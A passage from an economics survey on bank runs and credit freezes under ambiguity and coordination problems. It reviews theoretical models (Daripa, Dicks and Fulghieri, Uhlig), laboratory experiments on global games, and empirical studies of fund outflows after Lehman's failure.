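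Lenders who are certain of a public rescue have no reason to care what other lenders do. Daripa calls a bank with such lenders "too unexpected to fail", and argues that if a regulator lets one of these banks fail and lenders become even slightly less confident of a rescue, lending to the other banks like it will collapse. This would explain why lending froze after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. It would also be a reason not to break up large banks, if lenders expect a rescue of the whole bank but not of its parts.

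Expectations of rescue matter a great deal in this model, but a small change in them has a small effect, so the model does not support the claim about slight changes. A lender who thinks a rescue 99 per cent likely expects nearly the full payment even if everyone else refuses. In the example, coordination then matters only for θ between 0.800 and 0.802, so a complete collapse within that range affects hardly any banks. The range extends to 0.816 when the probability of rescue is 90 per cent, and reaches 1 only when that probability is zero.

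### Can slight pessimism stop all lending?

A lender who considers only the worst case is an extreme pessimist. The α-maxmin rule is milder. It gives weight α to an action's lowest expected payoff and the remaining weight to its highest:

V(a) = α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff).

At α = 1 this is the ordinary maxmin rule. The bet on Ellsberg's second urn, for example, is worth between 40 and 60. A person with α = 0.6 values it at 48 and prefers the first urn, while one with α = 0.4 values it at 52 and prefers the second. A person with α = ½ is indifferent between them.

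Daripa (2018), in *Credit Booms and Freezes*, gives lenders this rule to explain booms as well as freezes. The bank in this later model borrows 1 + ψ, puts 1 into a project and keeps ψ in cash. If too many lenders refuse, it must sell the project to other banks, which can pay only with the cash they hold. Lenders would have nothing to fear if the banks together held enough cash to pay a full price. Banks never hold that much in equilibrium, because at such a price each would gain by holding less. The coordination problem therefore follows from the model and is not assumed.

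The noise lies between −ε and ε, and the bias is at most ε^β in size, where β is between 0 and 1. As ε falls, the bound on the bias therefore shrinks more slowly than the noise. With β = ½, noise of ±0.01 comes with a possible bias of ±0.1, ten times as large, and noise of ±0.0001 comes with a possible bias of ±0.01, a hundred times as large.

Daripa concludes that when the noise is small, lenders refuse to roll over at every θ for which coordination matters if α is above one half, and roll over at every such θ if α is below one half. A shift from slight optimism to slight pessimism would turn a lending boom into a complete freeze, however good the assets. The two cases are swapped in the statement of the proposition, but α above one half means aversion in the text, the diagram and the proof.

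This result does not hold up. Suppose ψ is 0.5, the bank owes lenders 2 if the project succeeds, and the project would sell for 0.1. In a run, a lender who has rolled over gets 0.1, and one who has refused gets 0.4 on average. Rolling over therefore loses 0.3 if the bank fails and gains 2θ − 1 if it survives. Now consider a lender whose signal is at the common switching point and could be wrong by many times the noise. In her worst case θ is well below the run threshold, so she is certain that the bank fails. In her best case she is certain that it survives. She is indifferent when

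(1 − α)(2θ − 1) = 0.3α.

The solution is θ = 0.60 for α = 0.4, 0.65 for α = 0.5 and 0.73 for α = 0.6. The threshold rises with pessimism, and α = 0.5 is not a special case.

Daripa finds a jump because the proof uses a payoff formula that is valid only while the bias is small compared with the noise. With noise of ±0.01 and a bias of 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case survival probability of about −4.7. As the noise shrinks, this impossible value falls without limit and outweighs everything else in the lender's decision, although she can never lose more than 0.3.

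The next table compares the published result with the thresholds that follow when probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The noise is very small in every column. A threshold of 1 means that lending fails throughout the range where coordination matters.

| Weight on the worst case (α) | Threshold according to Daripa | Corrected, bias up to half the noise | Corrected, bias many times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
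| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio of bias to noise in the limit depends on how fast the bias shrinks. If the bias shrinks in proportion to the noise, the ratio stays constant, as in the third column. If the bias shrinks more slowly, as Daripa assumes, the last column applies. If it shrinks faster, the ambiguity disappears and the threshold is 0.80 for everybody. The threshold changes smoothly with α in all three cases.

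In the last column, mildly pessimistic lenders (α = 0.6) surprisingly have a lower threshold, 0.73, than they would without ambiguity. This bank needs two thirds of its debt to stay, so under the Laplacian belief a lender at the switching point gives it only a one-third chance of surviving. A lender with α = 0.6 who cannot rule out a very large bias gives survival a higher weight, 0.4. Large ambiguity therefore makes it harder for this bank to borrow only if α is above two thirds.

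The collapse in the 2015 model still occurs after the correction, because its lenders consider only the worst case. In the present example with α = 1, lenders refuse at every θ for which coordination matters once the possible bias reaches about a fifth of the noise. A sudden freeze thus requires strong pessimism, or a rise in α large enough to count as a change of outlook. Daripa's broader idea still holds, in that optimism can keep weak borrowers funded and pessimism can cut off sound ones, but these effects are a matter of degree and fundamentals still affect the outcome.

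### Doubt about the whole market

Ambiguity can also cause a crisis without private signals about a bank. In Caballero and Krishnamurthy's *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (2008), unusual events and untested financial products make investors question their understanding of the market. They know the shocks they face themselves, but not how closely these are correlated with other investors' shocks. If cash is scarce in the market as a whole, an increase in this uncertainty makes them hoard it and withdraw from risky investments.

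Each investor prepares for a case that cannot be true of all of them. Suppose a shock will hit two groups in turn, and there is only enough cash for whichever comes first. Both groups hold back cash because each fears being second, though they cannot both be second. In an earlier version, *Flight to Quality and Collective Risk Management*, Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2006) stress that investors know this collective scenario is impossible but still guard against their own part of it. Similarly, each of Laskar's two lenders acts as if her own signal were too high and the other's too low, though at most one of them can be right.

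This gives a central bank a reason to intervene even if it knows less than private investors about individual shocks. The impossible scenario does not affect its decisions because it has to consider the group as a whole. If it promises to lend in extreme events, investors can use the cash they were hoarding, and the benefit exceeds the value of the central bank's own loans. Daripa's model also relies on a promise of rescue, but that promise works by making each lender indifferent to what the others do.

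In Harald Uhlig's *A Model of a Systemic Bank Run* (2009), the potential buyers of a bank's assets are the ones in doubt. Distressed banks have to sell mortgage-backed and similar securities to outside investors, who accept them only at a steep discount. Uhlig compares two reasons for the discount. The investors may dislike uncertainty, or they may suspect that the sellers know which securities are bad, a problem called adverse selection.

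As more banks get into distress, the crisis deepens if buyers are uncertainty-averse, whereas under adverse selection a run becomes less likely, because a bank that must sell everything is not picking out its worst assets. Uhlig judges that uncertainty aversion fits 2008 better. In that version, a government could buy the securities above the market price, ease the crisis, and still earn taxpayers more than safe securities would. The comparison is evidence against adverse selection alone, but it does not rule out other reasons for a discount that grows with the volume of sales, such as a shortage of cash among buyers.

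### When aversion to uncertainty makes runs rarer

In all of these models, fear of the worst puts a bank in more danger, except when pessimism is mild in the corrected version of Daripa's model. Dicks and Fulghieri (2018), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Systemic Risk*, find that uncertainty-averse investors are slower to run on a single bank, but when they do run, they run on other banks too.

Each investor in the model has one unit in bank A and one in bank B, which invest in unrelated assets. She does not know either bank's chance of success, but she assumes that the product of the two chances is fixed, so they cannot both be at their lowest. If one is 20 per cent below its normal level, the other is 25 per cent above it. She uses the maxmin rule. There are no private signals, and a run means that bad public news makes an investor withdraw even if everybody else stays.

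Let p be a bank's normal chance of success, and let w_A and w_B be what the two banks would pay her if they succeed. The worst case is the one in which both banks contribute equally to her expected payoff, which makes staying in both worth

2p√(w_A × w_B).

Suppose each bank pays 1.10 on early withdrawal, and waiting is worth 1.375 in normal times. If the investor had money in only one bank, her worst case would be that the bank's chance of success was 40 per cent lower, so waiting would be worth only 0.825. Suppose bad news then reduces what bank A can pay. An uncertainty-neutral investor treats both chances of success as normal and judges each bank by itself.

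| Bank A's payoff after the news, as a share of the original | Staying in both | Leaving A only | Leaving both | Choice of an averse investor | Choice of a neutral investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.61 | 1.93 | 2.20 | stays in both | stays in both |
| 70% | 2.30 | 1.93 | 2.20 | stays in both | leaves A |
| 60% | 2.13 | 1.93 | 2.20 | leaves both | leaves A |

The three columns of values are for the averse investor. A neutral investor leaves bank A once its payoff falls below 80 per cent of the original. An averse investor stays until it falls below 64 per cent, the square of that figure. When bank A's payoff falls, she has less to lose there, and her worst case shifts towards bank B. She becomes more pessimistic about B and more optimistic about A, which keeps her in A for longer. If she leaves A, nothing offsets her fears about B, so she leaves B as well, even though there has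 been no bad news about it.

Both findings depend on the assumption that ties the two banks' chances of success together. If both chances could instead be 10 per cent below normal at the same time, waiting at either bank would be worth 1.24 to an averse investor before any news, whatever she held in the other. She would leave bank A once its payoff fell below 89 per cent of the original, sooner than a neutral investor would, and she would stay in B. Aversion would make runs on a single bank more common, as in Ui's and Laskar's models, and there would be no contagion.

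Dicks and Fulghieri defend the tie with a statistical argument. They let investors consider every set of probabilities that falls within a limit on implausibility, measured by relative entropy from a reference set. If the banks' returns are independent, the implausibility of a low chance at A adds to that of a low chance at B, so a case in which both are very low falls outside the limit. This resembles holding both bets on Ellsberg's second urn, where the worst case for one is the best case for the other. The argument is convincing for doubts about particular banks but weaker in a general crisis, when investors fear a common cause that would hurt every bank.

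They therefore extend the model to many banks and add doubt about the economy as a whole, which investors cannot offset by spreading their money. In the example, if this doubt could lower every bank's chance of success by more than about 20 per cent, a run on any one bank would spread to the rest. Above about 30 per cent, banks would stop making risky loans altogether. With more banks, doubts about a single bank are less likely to cause contagion, because an investor who leaves it still has many others, but more banks could be the source of bad news.

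Lending can also stop when doubt about the economy is low, because banks have a coordination problem of their own. If bank B holds only safe assets, bank A is the investor's only source of uncertainty, and she judges A by its lowest chance of success. In the example, A's loans would then be worth 0.85 per unit to her, so A holds only safe assets too. This gives B the same reason to hold only safe assets. Extra cash from the central bank would not change this, since neither bank is short of cash.

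In Dicks and Fulghieri's model, contagion passes from bank A to bank B only through people with money in both, whereas in Uhlig's model it passes through asset prices. In 2004, Goldstein and Pauzner described another route through shared investors, in which losses at one bank make people poorer and so less willing to bear risk at another. Dicks and Fulghieri argue that only a large loss would spread this way, while a fairly small one can be enough in their own model. They conclude that after a severe shock to one bank, the central bank may have to support the healthy ones, and that it should buy assets from the unaffected bank instead of the one with the bad news.

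## Tests in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers choose the bank's fundamental and the noise in depositors' signals, which nobody can measure at a real bank. They can therefore calculate where people should switch from withdrawing to staying and compare that with where they actually switch. Such experiments can test whether each person has a single switching point, whether it lies where the calculation puts it, and whether it moves as predicted when payoffs or noise change. The theory could be right about one of these predictions and wrong about another. A regulator who wants to know whether a policy will make runs rarer relies mostly on the third.

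### Groups with public or private information

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared groups in which everyone saw the fundamental with groups that received private signals. The details below come from an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002). In all, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona took part in 25 sessions of 15 people each.

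In an experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, each student chose between A, which paid a fixed sum T, and B, which paid Y if enough of the group chose B and nothing otherwise. Y was equally likely to lie anywhere from 10 to 90, and the number of B choices required was 15(80 − Y)/Z, rounded up. The researchers had currency attacks in mind, but the payoffs also fit a bank. Choosing A is like withdrawing a safe sum, and choosing B is like staying. A bank with a higher Y pays more and needs fewer people to stay.

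In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw a private signal within 10 of Y. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and the students saw the results after each round. Halfway through, T changed from 20 to 50 or from 50 to 20. Average earnings were between €14 and €22.

A student's choices fit a switching point if every signal at which she chose A was lower than every signal at which she chose B. Among students new to the game, 92 per cent of strategies fitted a switching point and avoided choices that were bad whatever the other students did. The share was 72 per cent in the first round. In the last four rounds, at least 13 of the 15 students in every session met both conditions.

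This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because switching points were just as common when everyone saw Y. Without private noise, the theory allows many other patterns of behaviour. Heinemann and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that a switching point is the best reply both to people who use switching points and to people who choose at random.

The next table compares levels. The observed figures are the average values of Y at which B began to succeed. If the students had trusted one another completely, B would have succeeded whenever Y was above T.

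| T | Z | Predicted switching point, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 60 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the groups switched within 3 points of the predicted value. With a safe payoff of 50, they switched 8 and 11 points below the prediction, not far above 50 itself, so the students were less cautious in that case than the theory predicted.

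The thresholds moved in the predicted direction. Heinemann and colleagues find that T and Z together explain 82 per cent of the variation between groups. The effect of Z is more informative than that of T, because Z changes only how many others a student needs to join her in choosing B, not what she earns if everybody does. When Y is 50, for example, B requires 5 students if Z is 100 and 8 if Z is 60. Reducing Z from 100 to 60 raised the threshold with private signals by 15 points when T was 20 (the prediction was 9) and by 2 points when T was 50 (the prediction was 5). Students who cared only about their own stake would not have reacted to the change. Records of runs at weak banks cannot isolate this effect. The experiment can, but its evidence rests on only four sessions with Z at 100.

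Public information lowered the threshold by 2.45 points on average, a small difference but significant at the 2 per cent level. If the experiment is interpreted as a bank run, people who all saw Y stayed with slightly weaker banks. Public information did not make groups less predictable, although one might expect it to if several equilibria were available to them. With T at 20 and Z at 60, the standard deviation of the threshold across groups was 4.5 when everyone saw Y and 4.0 with private signals. With T at 50, the corresponding figures were 2.2 and 2.8.

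The order of the two halves mattered more than the kind of information. At T = 20, groups that had first played at T = 50 had thresholds about 5 points lower than groups that started at T = 20. In the theory, earlier rounds with other payoffs should make no difference. Many students said they chose B whenever their number exceeded T by at least some fixed margin. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these students carried a small margin over from the first half to the second.

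### One decision, without practice

Depositors seldom make 160 decisions with feedback. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Ioannou and Makris (2019) gave 220 students at Southampton £12 each and let them make one decision online. Each student could pay £9 to register for a £12.50 prize, which registrants received only if at least 16 people registered. In a second version, the fee was £10 and at least 15 people had to register.

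Some groups knew both the prize and the number of players, which was 17. Others played a global game in which they also knew the number of players, but each player saw only a private signal within 5 of a number Y. The prize was half of Y, and the number of registrations required fell as Y rose. Y was 25, so the prize and the requirement were the same as for the first groups. The remaining groups knew the prize but not the number of players, which came from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 17. Ioannou and Makris showed them the odds as a roulette wheel with slots of unequal size.

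| What students did not know | Registered, fee £9 | Registered, fee £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| The exact value of Y | 15 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| The number of players | 2 of 40 | 2 of 44 |

In the global game, the theory predicts that nobody will register after any of the possible hints. A student with the Laplacian belief thinks there is only a 2 in 17 chance that at least 15 of the 16 others will register, so a £12.50 prize is worth about £1.50 to her, far less than the £9 fee. Nearly half the students registered anyway, and they did not behave significantly differently from fully informed students (p = 0.81 and 0.63 for the two fees). The groups with an unknown number of players differed sharply from the fully informed ones (p below 0.001).

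Ioannou and Makris conclude that uncertainty about the number of players affects people more than noise about fundamentals. But the Poisson game was the easier of the two tests. Even if every player registered, the Poisson formula gave a student only a 72 per cent chance that enough others were playing, so the prize was worth £8.99 to her when the fee was £9, and £9.99 when it was £10. Without thinking about what the others would do, she could see that registering would lose her money on average, whereas in the global game she had to consider the others' hints and reasoning.

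The single decisions also cast doubt on how naturally people use switching points. A higher hint meant a larger prize and a lower requirement, so more students should have registered after high hints. In the two global games together, 19 of the 36 students with hints from 20 to 24 registered, but only 12 of the 32 with hints from 25 to 29 did. The range of hints was narrow and the numbers are small, but they show no sign of a switching point. Heinemann and colleagues had listed their signals in random order to avoid suggesting one, but a student with ten signals on her screen could easily rank them, and after each round she could see which choices had paid.

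### More noise makes people more cautious

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, kept the payoffs fixed and varied the noise. They recruited 202 students at New York University, who played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. In bank terms, staying cost 18 and returned θ if the bank survived, while withdrawing paid 0. The bank always failed if θ was below 0 and always survived if θ was at least 100. In between, it survived only if both players stayed. Each θ came from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50.

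If both players could see θ and trusted each other, they would stay whenever it was above 18, the efficient threshold. When signals have almost no noise, a player at the common switching point believes her partner has a one-half chance of staying, so she needs a θ of 36 to cover her cost. Noisier signals should lower the switching point, because players then rely more on their prior expectation of 50, which favours staying.

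| Standard deviation of the noise | Predicted switching point | Observed | Observed when players also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anywhere from 18 to 100 | 21.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

About 93 per cent of players with noisy signals used a switching point in the last 25 rounds, but all three of their averages in the third column differ from the predictions at the 1 per cent level. The switching point was significantly lower with noise of 1 than with noise of 10 or 20, and the switching points at 10 and 20 did not differ significantly from each other. As the noise fell, players moved towards the efficient threshold of 18, not towards 36 as predicted. With no noise, more than three quarters of players switched at exactly 18.

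By departing from the theory, players earned more when signals were precise and slightly less when they were noisy. With noise of 1, they averaged 34.5 tokens, compared with 23.6 if they had followed the theory. With noise of 20, they averaged 29.7, compared with 31.4. Players kept the same partner for 50 rounds, which might have taught them to cooperate, but Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds at low noise when they changed the pairs after every round.

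A second team obtained the same reversal in larger groups. In *Information quality and regime change*, Helland, Iachan and colleagues had 160 students in Oslo play in groups of 10. They used Heinemann and colleagues' payoffs with T = 20 and Z = 60, adjusted because their groups were smaller than Heinemann's, and drew Y from 0 to 100. Signals lay within 10 of Y in eight groups and within 20 in the other eight.

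The predicted switching points were 41.4 with the smaller noise and 37.8 with the larger. In the first round, the groups averaged 37.1 with the smaller noise and 42.8 with the larger. A one-sided test that treats each group as one observation gives p = 0.08 for this rise, which is weak evidence on its own. The data reject the predicted fall of 3.6 points (p = 0.03). The two averages moved closer together in later rounds, although Helland and colleagues report similar results when they use all eight rounds.

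The first experiment, by Heinemann and colleagues, also fits this pattern. With T at 20 and Z at 60, private noise should have lowered the threshold slightly, from 44.0 to 41.8, but the groups with private signals had a higher threshold than those that saw Y.

These results matter for banks because the payoffs resemble those of Goldstein and Pauzner's deposit contract, in which the gain from staying depends on the fundamental only if the bank survives. Iachan and Nenov had shown that more precise signals should make runs more likely in that case, but the students ran less when their signals were more precise. Szkup and Trevino take this as a possible argument for transparency in financial regulation.

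### What players believe about one another

A player could switch at the wrong point because she misjudges the fundamental, θ, or because she misjudges what her partner will do. To separate the two causes, Szkup and Trevino asked 58 of their subjects in every round to guess θ and to state the probability that the partner had stayed, and paid them for accurate answers.

Players estimated θ well. The correct weights on the private signal at the three noise levels were 0.99, 0.96 and 0.86, and the players' average weights were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. Their beliefs about their partners were further from the theory. Players thought their partners more likely to stay than the theory implied when signals were precise, and less likely when signals were very noisy.

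When noise is small, a player is indifferent if the probability that her partner stays, multiplied by θ, equals 18. A switching point of 27.4 therefore fits a belief of 66 per cent, and one of 19.2 fits a belief of 94 per cent, where the theory requires 50. Szkup and Trevino represent this as a bias α, which players wrongly add to their partner's signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With a flat prior, a player at the common switching point then gives her partner a probability of staying of

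Φ(α/√2)

instead of one half. The bias is positive when signals are precise and negative when they are noisy. If it grows as the noise vanishes, the switching point approaches 18.

The reported beliefs were biased only relative to the equilibrium, since they were close to what the partners actually did. A pair that has settled on a switching point near 19 also has few chances to learn that it differs from the equilibrium one, because θ is spread so widely that a signal within 2 points of 19 comes up about once in 50 rounds. At other values, the signal is precise enough for a player to be almost certain what her partner will do.

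This could explain why efficient play lasts, but not why noisy signals make people pessimistic about what others will do. Szkup and Trevino leave the origin of this bias open. Helland and colleagues point out that the model can fit the reversal because α may take a different value at each noise level. However, the beliefs that participants reported are separate evidence that α does differ across noise levels.

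Helland and colleagues prefer an explanation based on limited reasoning, known as level-k thinking. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else will stay, whatever their signals. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1. Helland and colleagues estimated the share of each type from the first round and added a group that plays the equilibrium.

| Type of player | Estimated share | Switching point, noise ±10 | Switching point, noise ±20 |
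|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 22% | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Level 2 | 56% | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| Equilibrium | 22% | 52.1 | 51.7 |

Level-2 players produce most of the reversal. They expect others to stay at any signal above about 21. A level-2 player with a signal of 34 and noise of ±10 knows that nobody's signal is below 14, so most of the others probably have signals above 21. If the noise is ±20, some signals could be as low as −6, and she needs a higher signal to stay.

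The shares are the same at both noise levels, so this model is less flexible than one with a separate bias for each level. But it depends on the assumption that players dislike risk, which the switching points in the table include. Without that assumption, the estimate classes 71 per cent of players as equilibrium players, whose switching point falls as noise rises. The model also attributes 94 per cent of choices to a random process that merely favours the better action, so the types describe tendencies rather than rules people followed.

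Szkup and Trevino rejected level-k thinking as an explanation of their data because it worked only if the simplest players' behaviour changed with the noise in a particular way. They also tested two other standard accounts. In one, players think that others may choose at random regardless of their signals. In the other, players make errors, but less often when an error would reduce their payoff more. Neither account could reproduce the switching points at all three noise levels.

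Knightian uncertainty is another possible explanation. Szkup and Trevino's subjects knew the odds, but it is hard to work out what a partner will do from a very noisy signal, and some players with the noisiest signals gave even odds whatever they had seen. People who cannot do the calculation may treat known odds as unknown and choose the safe action. That would explain caution when signals are noisy but not optimism when they are precise, and neither experiment was designed to test this explanation.

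### A message with no information

With sufficiently precise private signals, the theory leaves no role for sunspots. Heinemann and Moradi (2018), in *Sunspots in Global Games*, tested this in Berlin with 176 subjects in 22 groups of eight. Action A paid 33, while action B paid 58 if enough of the group chose it and 8 otherwise. The number required was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Eight groups saw this number, and the others received signals of it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in six groups and 2 in eight.

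Before choosing, a subject could pay 1 to see a message, either "choose A" or "choose B". Everyone knew that the computer picked the message at random and that every buyer would see the same one. A player who follows the standard theory would never buy the message.

About 70 per cent of subjects bought the message at least once, and they followed it in 83 per cent of those cases. Over a whole session, only about 10 per cent of decisions followed the message, and the share fell from about 15 per cent in the first three rounds to 7.5 per cent in the last three. In seven of the 22 groups, following the message was the most likely choice for some range of signals in at least one block of three rounds. Only two groups had such a range in every block.

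Most groups thus ended up ignoring the message, as the theory predicts. Some subjects, however, had two switching points and followed the message in the range between them. The share of such strategies fell by 0.9 percentage points a round when everybody saw the required number (p = 0.01) and rose by 1.1 points a round when signals were noisiest (p = 0.006).

Heinemann and Moradi explain this by supposing that each player expects a share p of the others to follow the message whatever their signals. When the outcome is close, these followers would decide whether B succeeds, so it pays to follow the message too. In a large group with almost exact signals, and with the costs used here, this happens over a range of required shares whose width is

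p − 0.08(1 − p).

The range exists when p is above about 7 per cent. The followers do not have to be real, and the players overestimated their number, expecting on average twice as many people to read the message as actually did.

### Signals of unknown quality

In all these experiments the subjects knew how noisy their signals were. Kawagoe and Ui withheld that information in an experiment published in 2013. According to Laskar, who adapted their model, they used the rollover game with two lenders, collateral worth c and unbiased signals. The noise is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum, and under ambiguity the lenders do not know that maximum. Kawagoe and Ui's theoretical analysis covers values of c from 3/8 to 5/8.

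This range makes it possible to tell ambiguous signals apart from poor ones. Suppose c is 0.6. With noise of up to ±γ, where γ is at most one half, the switching point is

x\* = 1 − γ(1 − 2√(2c − 1)),

which is 0.989 for noise of ±0.1 and 0.958 for noise of ±0.4. Lenders who know that their signals are poor therefore roll over slightly more often. Lenders who know only that γ lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and who follow the maxmin rule, use the higher switching point of 0.989. Compared with signals known to be poor, ambiguity makes them refuse more often.

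Ui reports in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* that laboratory data supported the predicted effect of ambiguity. This is the most direct evidence so far that doubt about the quality of information makes lenders withdraw, but it is limited to two lenders and to the direction of the effect.

Refusals can increase even when people are not averse to ambiguity. For example, a lender with c at 0.6 who does not mind ambiguity and gives equal weight to noise of ±0.1 and ±0.4 switches at 0.983, about four fifths of the way from 0.958 to 0.989. To isolate aversion to ambiguity, an experiment has to compare people who do not know the odds of each noise level with people who do. In this example, the two groups' switching points would differ by only 0.006, so the comparison would need larger noise or a great many subjects.

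### From students to depositors

Two people coordinate more easily than a large group. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs reached the best outcome even under unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after they had succeeded in easier games. The near-efficient behaviour of Szkup and Trevino's pairs is therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's depositors would leave their money in. Szkup and Trevino claim only that better information makes coordination more likely, and do not predict a rate of success. The reversed effect of noise is better supported, since it appeared in groups of ten as well as in pairs.

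The stakes were also lower in the laboratory. A student who misjudged the others lost a few euros, or at most a £10 fee, while a depositor without insurance could lose her savings. When more is at stake, people who dislike risk need a higher chance of success before they stay, so real switching points may be higher than those in the laboratory. The size of the stakes affects the level of the switching point more than the direction in which it moves when payoffs or information change.

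Practice may matter more than either. Most of the evidence for orderly switching points comes from people who made the same kind of decision dozens of times and saw the results. In Ioannou and Makris's experiment, students decided only once, which is closer to a depositor's first run. About half of those who knew the number of players took the risk, even though they all had much the same information. A theory in which everyone on the same side of a threshold acts alike describes them badly. Professional lenders who roll over debt every week have more practice, so the experiments with repeated rounds are probably a better guide to how they act.

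The safe action in these games also paid the same however many people chose it. A bank can run out of money, so the payoff from withdrawing depends on how many others withdraw, and this dependence made Goldstein and Pauzner's model hard to solve. The students all chose at once, whereas people in a line at a bank can see some of those ahead of them.

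## Tests on banks and funds

Nobody records the signals that depositors at a real bank receive. Researchers have to infer from withdrawals, balance sheets and published news whether depositors feared that others would withdraw or were worried only about the state of the bank.

### Why clustered withdrawals prove little

Suppose half of a bank's depositors withdraw on the same morning. They may have withdrawn because each expected the others to, or because a local newspaper reported that the bank's largest borrower was bankrupt, which would give every reader a reason to withdraw whatever the others did. A researcher who sees the withdrawals but not the newspaper cannot tell the two cases apart, which economists call an identification problem. Adding published information to the analysis does not solve it, because depositors may know things that the researcher does not.

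Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, instead compared investors who get similar bad news but differ in how much they would lose if others withdrew. If investors care only about fundamentals, this difference should not affect what they do. In a global game, stronger complementarity, meaning a larger loss from others' withdrawals, raises the run threshold, so more of the investors who face it should leave after the same news.

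Such a comparison can show that investors respond to what others might do, but not that private signals produce a single threshold. A model in which sunspots trigger runs more often at weak banks could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they test complementarity and the global-game structure together.

### Funds with liquid and illiquid assets

An open-end mutual fund lets investors redeem their shares on any day at that day's closing value. The fund usually sells assets on later days to pay them, so the investors who stay bear most of the trading costs. Chen and colleagues estimate that if investors redeem 20 per cent of a typical fund in a month, those who stay lose about 0.37 per cent of their money. The loss rises to 0.76 per cent if investors redeem 37 per cent. It is larger if the fund owns hard-to-sell assets, such as shares in small companies.

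The sample covers 4,393 American equity funds from 1995 to 2005, of which 1,227 held mainly illiquid assets. The table shows how much a fund's net inflow fell, as a percentage of its assets, for each percentage point by which its monthly return trailed the market over the previous six months.

| Investors | Liquid funds | Illiquid funds |
|---|---|---|
| All investors | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| All investors in funds held mostly by small investors | 0.24 | 0.44 |
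| All investors in funds held mostly by institutions | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Institutions in funds held mostly by small investors | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Institutions in funds held mostly by institutions | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Outflows were about 50% more sensitive to bad performance in illiquid funds than in liquid ones. The third row is also consistent with the theory, because an investor who owns a large part of a fund knows that if she stays, her own money will not add to the damage from outflows.

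The main threat to this comparison is that bad returns may be a worse sign for an illiquid fund's future performance. Chen and colleagues checked whether poor performance lasted longer in illiquid funds and found no sign that it did. They repeated the check on 142 closed-end funds, whose investors cannot redeem, so withdrawals could not have affected the returns. Performance was again no more persistent in the illiquid funds.

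Investors in illiquid funds might also be more alert. The last two rows of the table are evidence against this, since institutions reacted more strongly to illiquidity only when the fund's other investors were mostly small, although the difference in the fourth row is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investors may also have feared a fall in the price of the assets rather than costs within the fund. People who own thinly traded shares directly also want to sell before others do. That would still be a coordination problem, but closing the fund to redemptions would not solve it.

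The effect is small in money terms. An illiquid fund that trailed the market by 2 percentage points a month lost an extra 0.28 per cent of its assets. Most of the sample comes from calm periods, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a crisis. Corporate bonds are often harder to sell than shares, and Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017), in *Investor flows and fragility in corporate bond funds*, found that investors in bond funds react more strongly to bad performance than to good, the opposite of investors in equity funds.

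### Investors who own the same portfolio

Money market funds hold short-term debt and normally let investors redeem each share for exactly $1. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers failed, the Reserve Primary Fund announced that its shares were worth less than $1. Institutions withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within the week, although many of those funds held little or no Lehman debt.

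*Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2016) uses daily data on withdrawals from these funds. A fund often sells several classes of shares, with lower fees for people who invest more. All the classes have a claim on the same assets, so differences between their outflows cannot come from differences in the portfolio.

Their model adds inattentive investors to a global game, and an online appendix outlines the proof of its main result. We can see the effect in the rollover game. If only a share μ of lenders pay attention and the rest always roll over, the run threshold with a flat prior falls from c to

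θ\* = μc.

With collateral worth 0.7, the threshold is 0.70 if all investors pay attention and 0.35 if half do. An attentive investor should therefore be more likely to leave a fund when many of the others are attentive too. Inattention also makes a single equilibrium easier to obtain, because halving the attentive share μ cuts the required precision of private signals to a quarter.

The data cover 258 share classes in 123 funds, which lost 12.8 per cent of their assets on average in the week after Lehman's failure. Funds with more large investors lost more (a correlation of 0.27). The share of large investors was almost uncorrelated with the yield or liquidity of a fund's portfolio, so riskier assets do not easily explain the difference. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, the classes with the lowest fees, open only to the very largest investors, lost an additional 35 per cent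 or so of their assets.

Large investors may have left first because they were better informed, even if they did not fear withdrawals by others. But they also reacted more strongly to smaller investors' withdrawals on the previous day when smaller investors owned more of the fund. This is better evidence that they feared the cost of those withdrawals, though it only partly separates fear from information, because withdrawals from a bigger class may also be more informative about the fund.

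Besides their private signals, investors who subscribed to the database could also see a fund's outflows from the previous day before deciding whether to withdraw. Visible withdrawals can bring back multiple equilibria, and outcomes did vary widely across funds. On 17 September the median institutional fund lost about 2 per cent of its assets, while one fund in ten lost more than 15 per cent. Differences in the funds' assets and owners explained part of this gap, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

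### Investors who can leave on different dates

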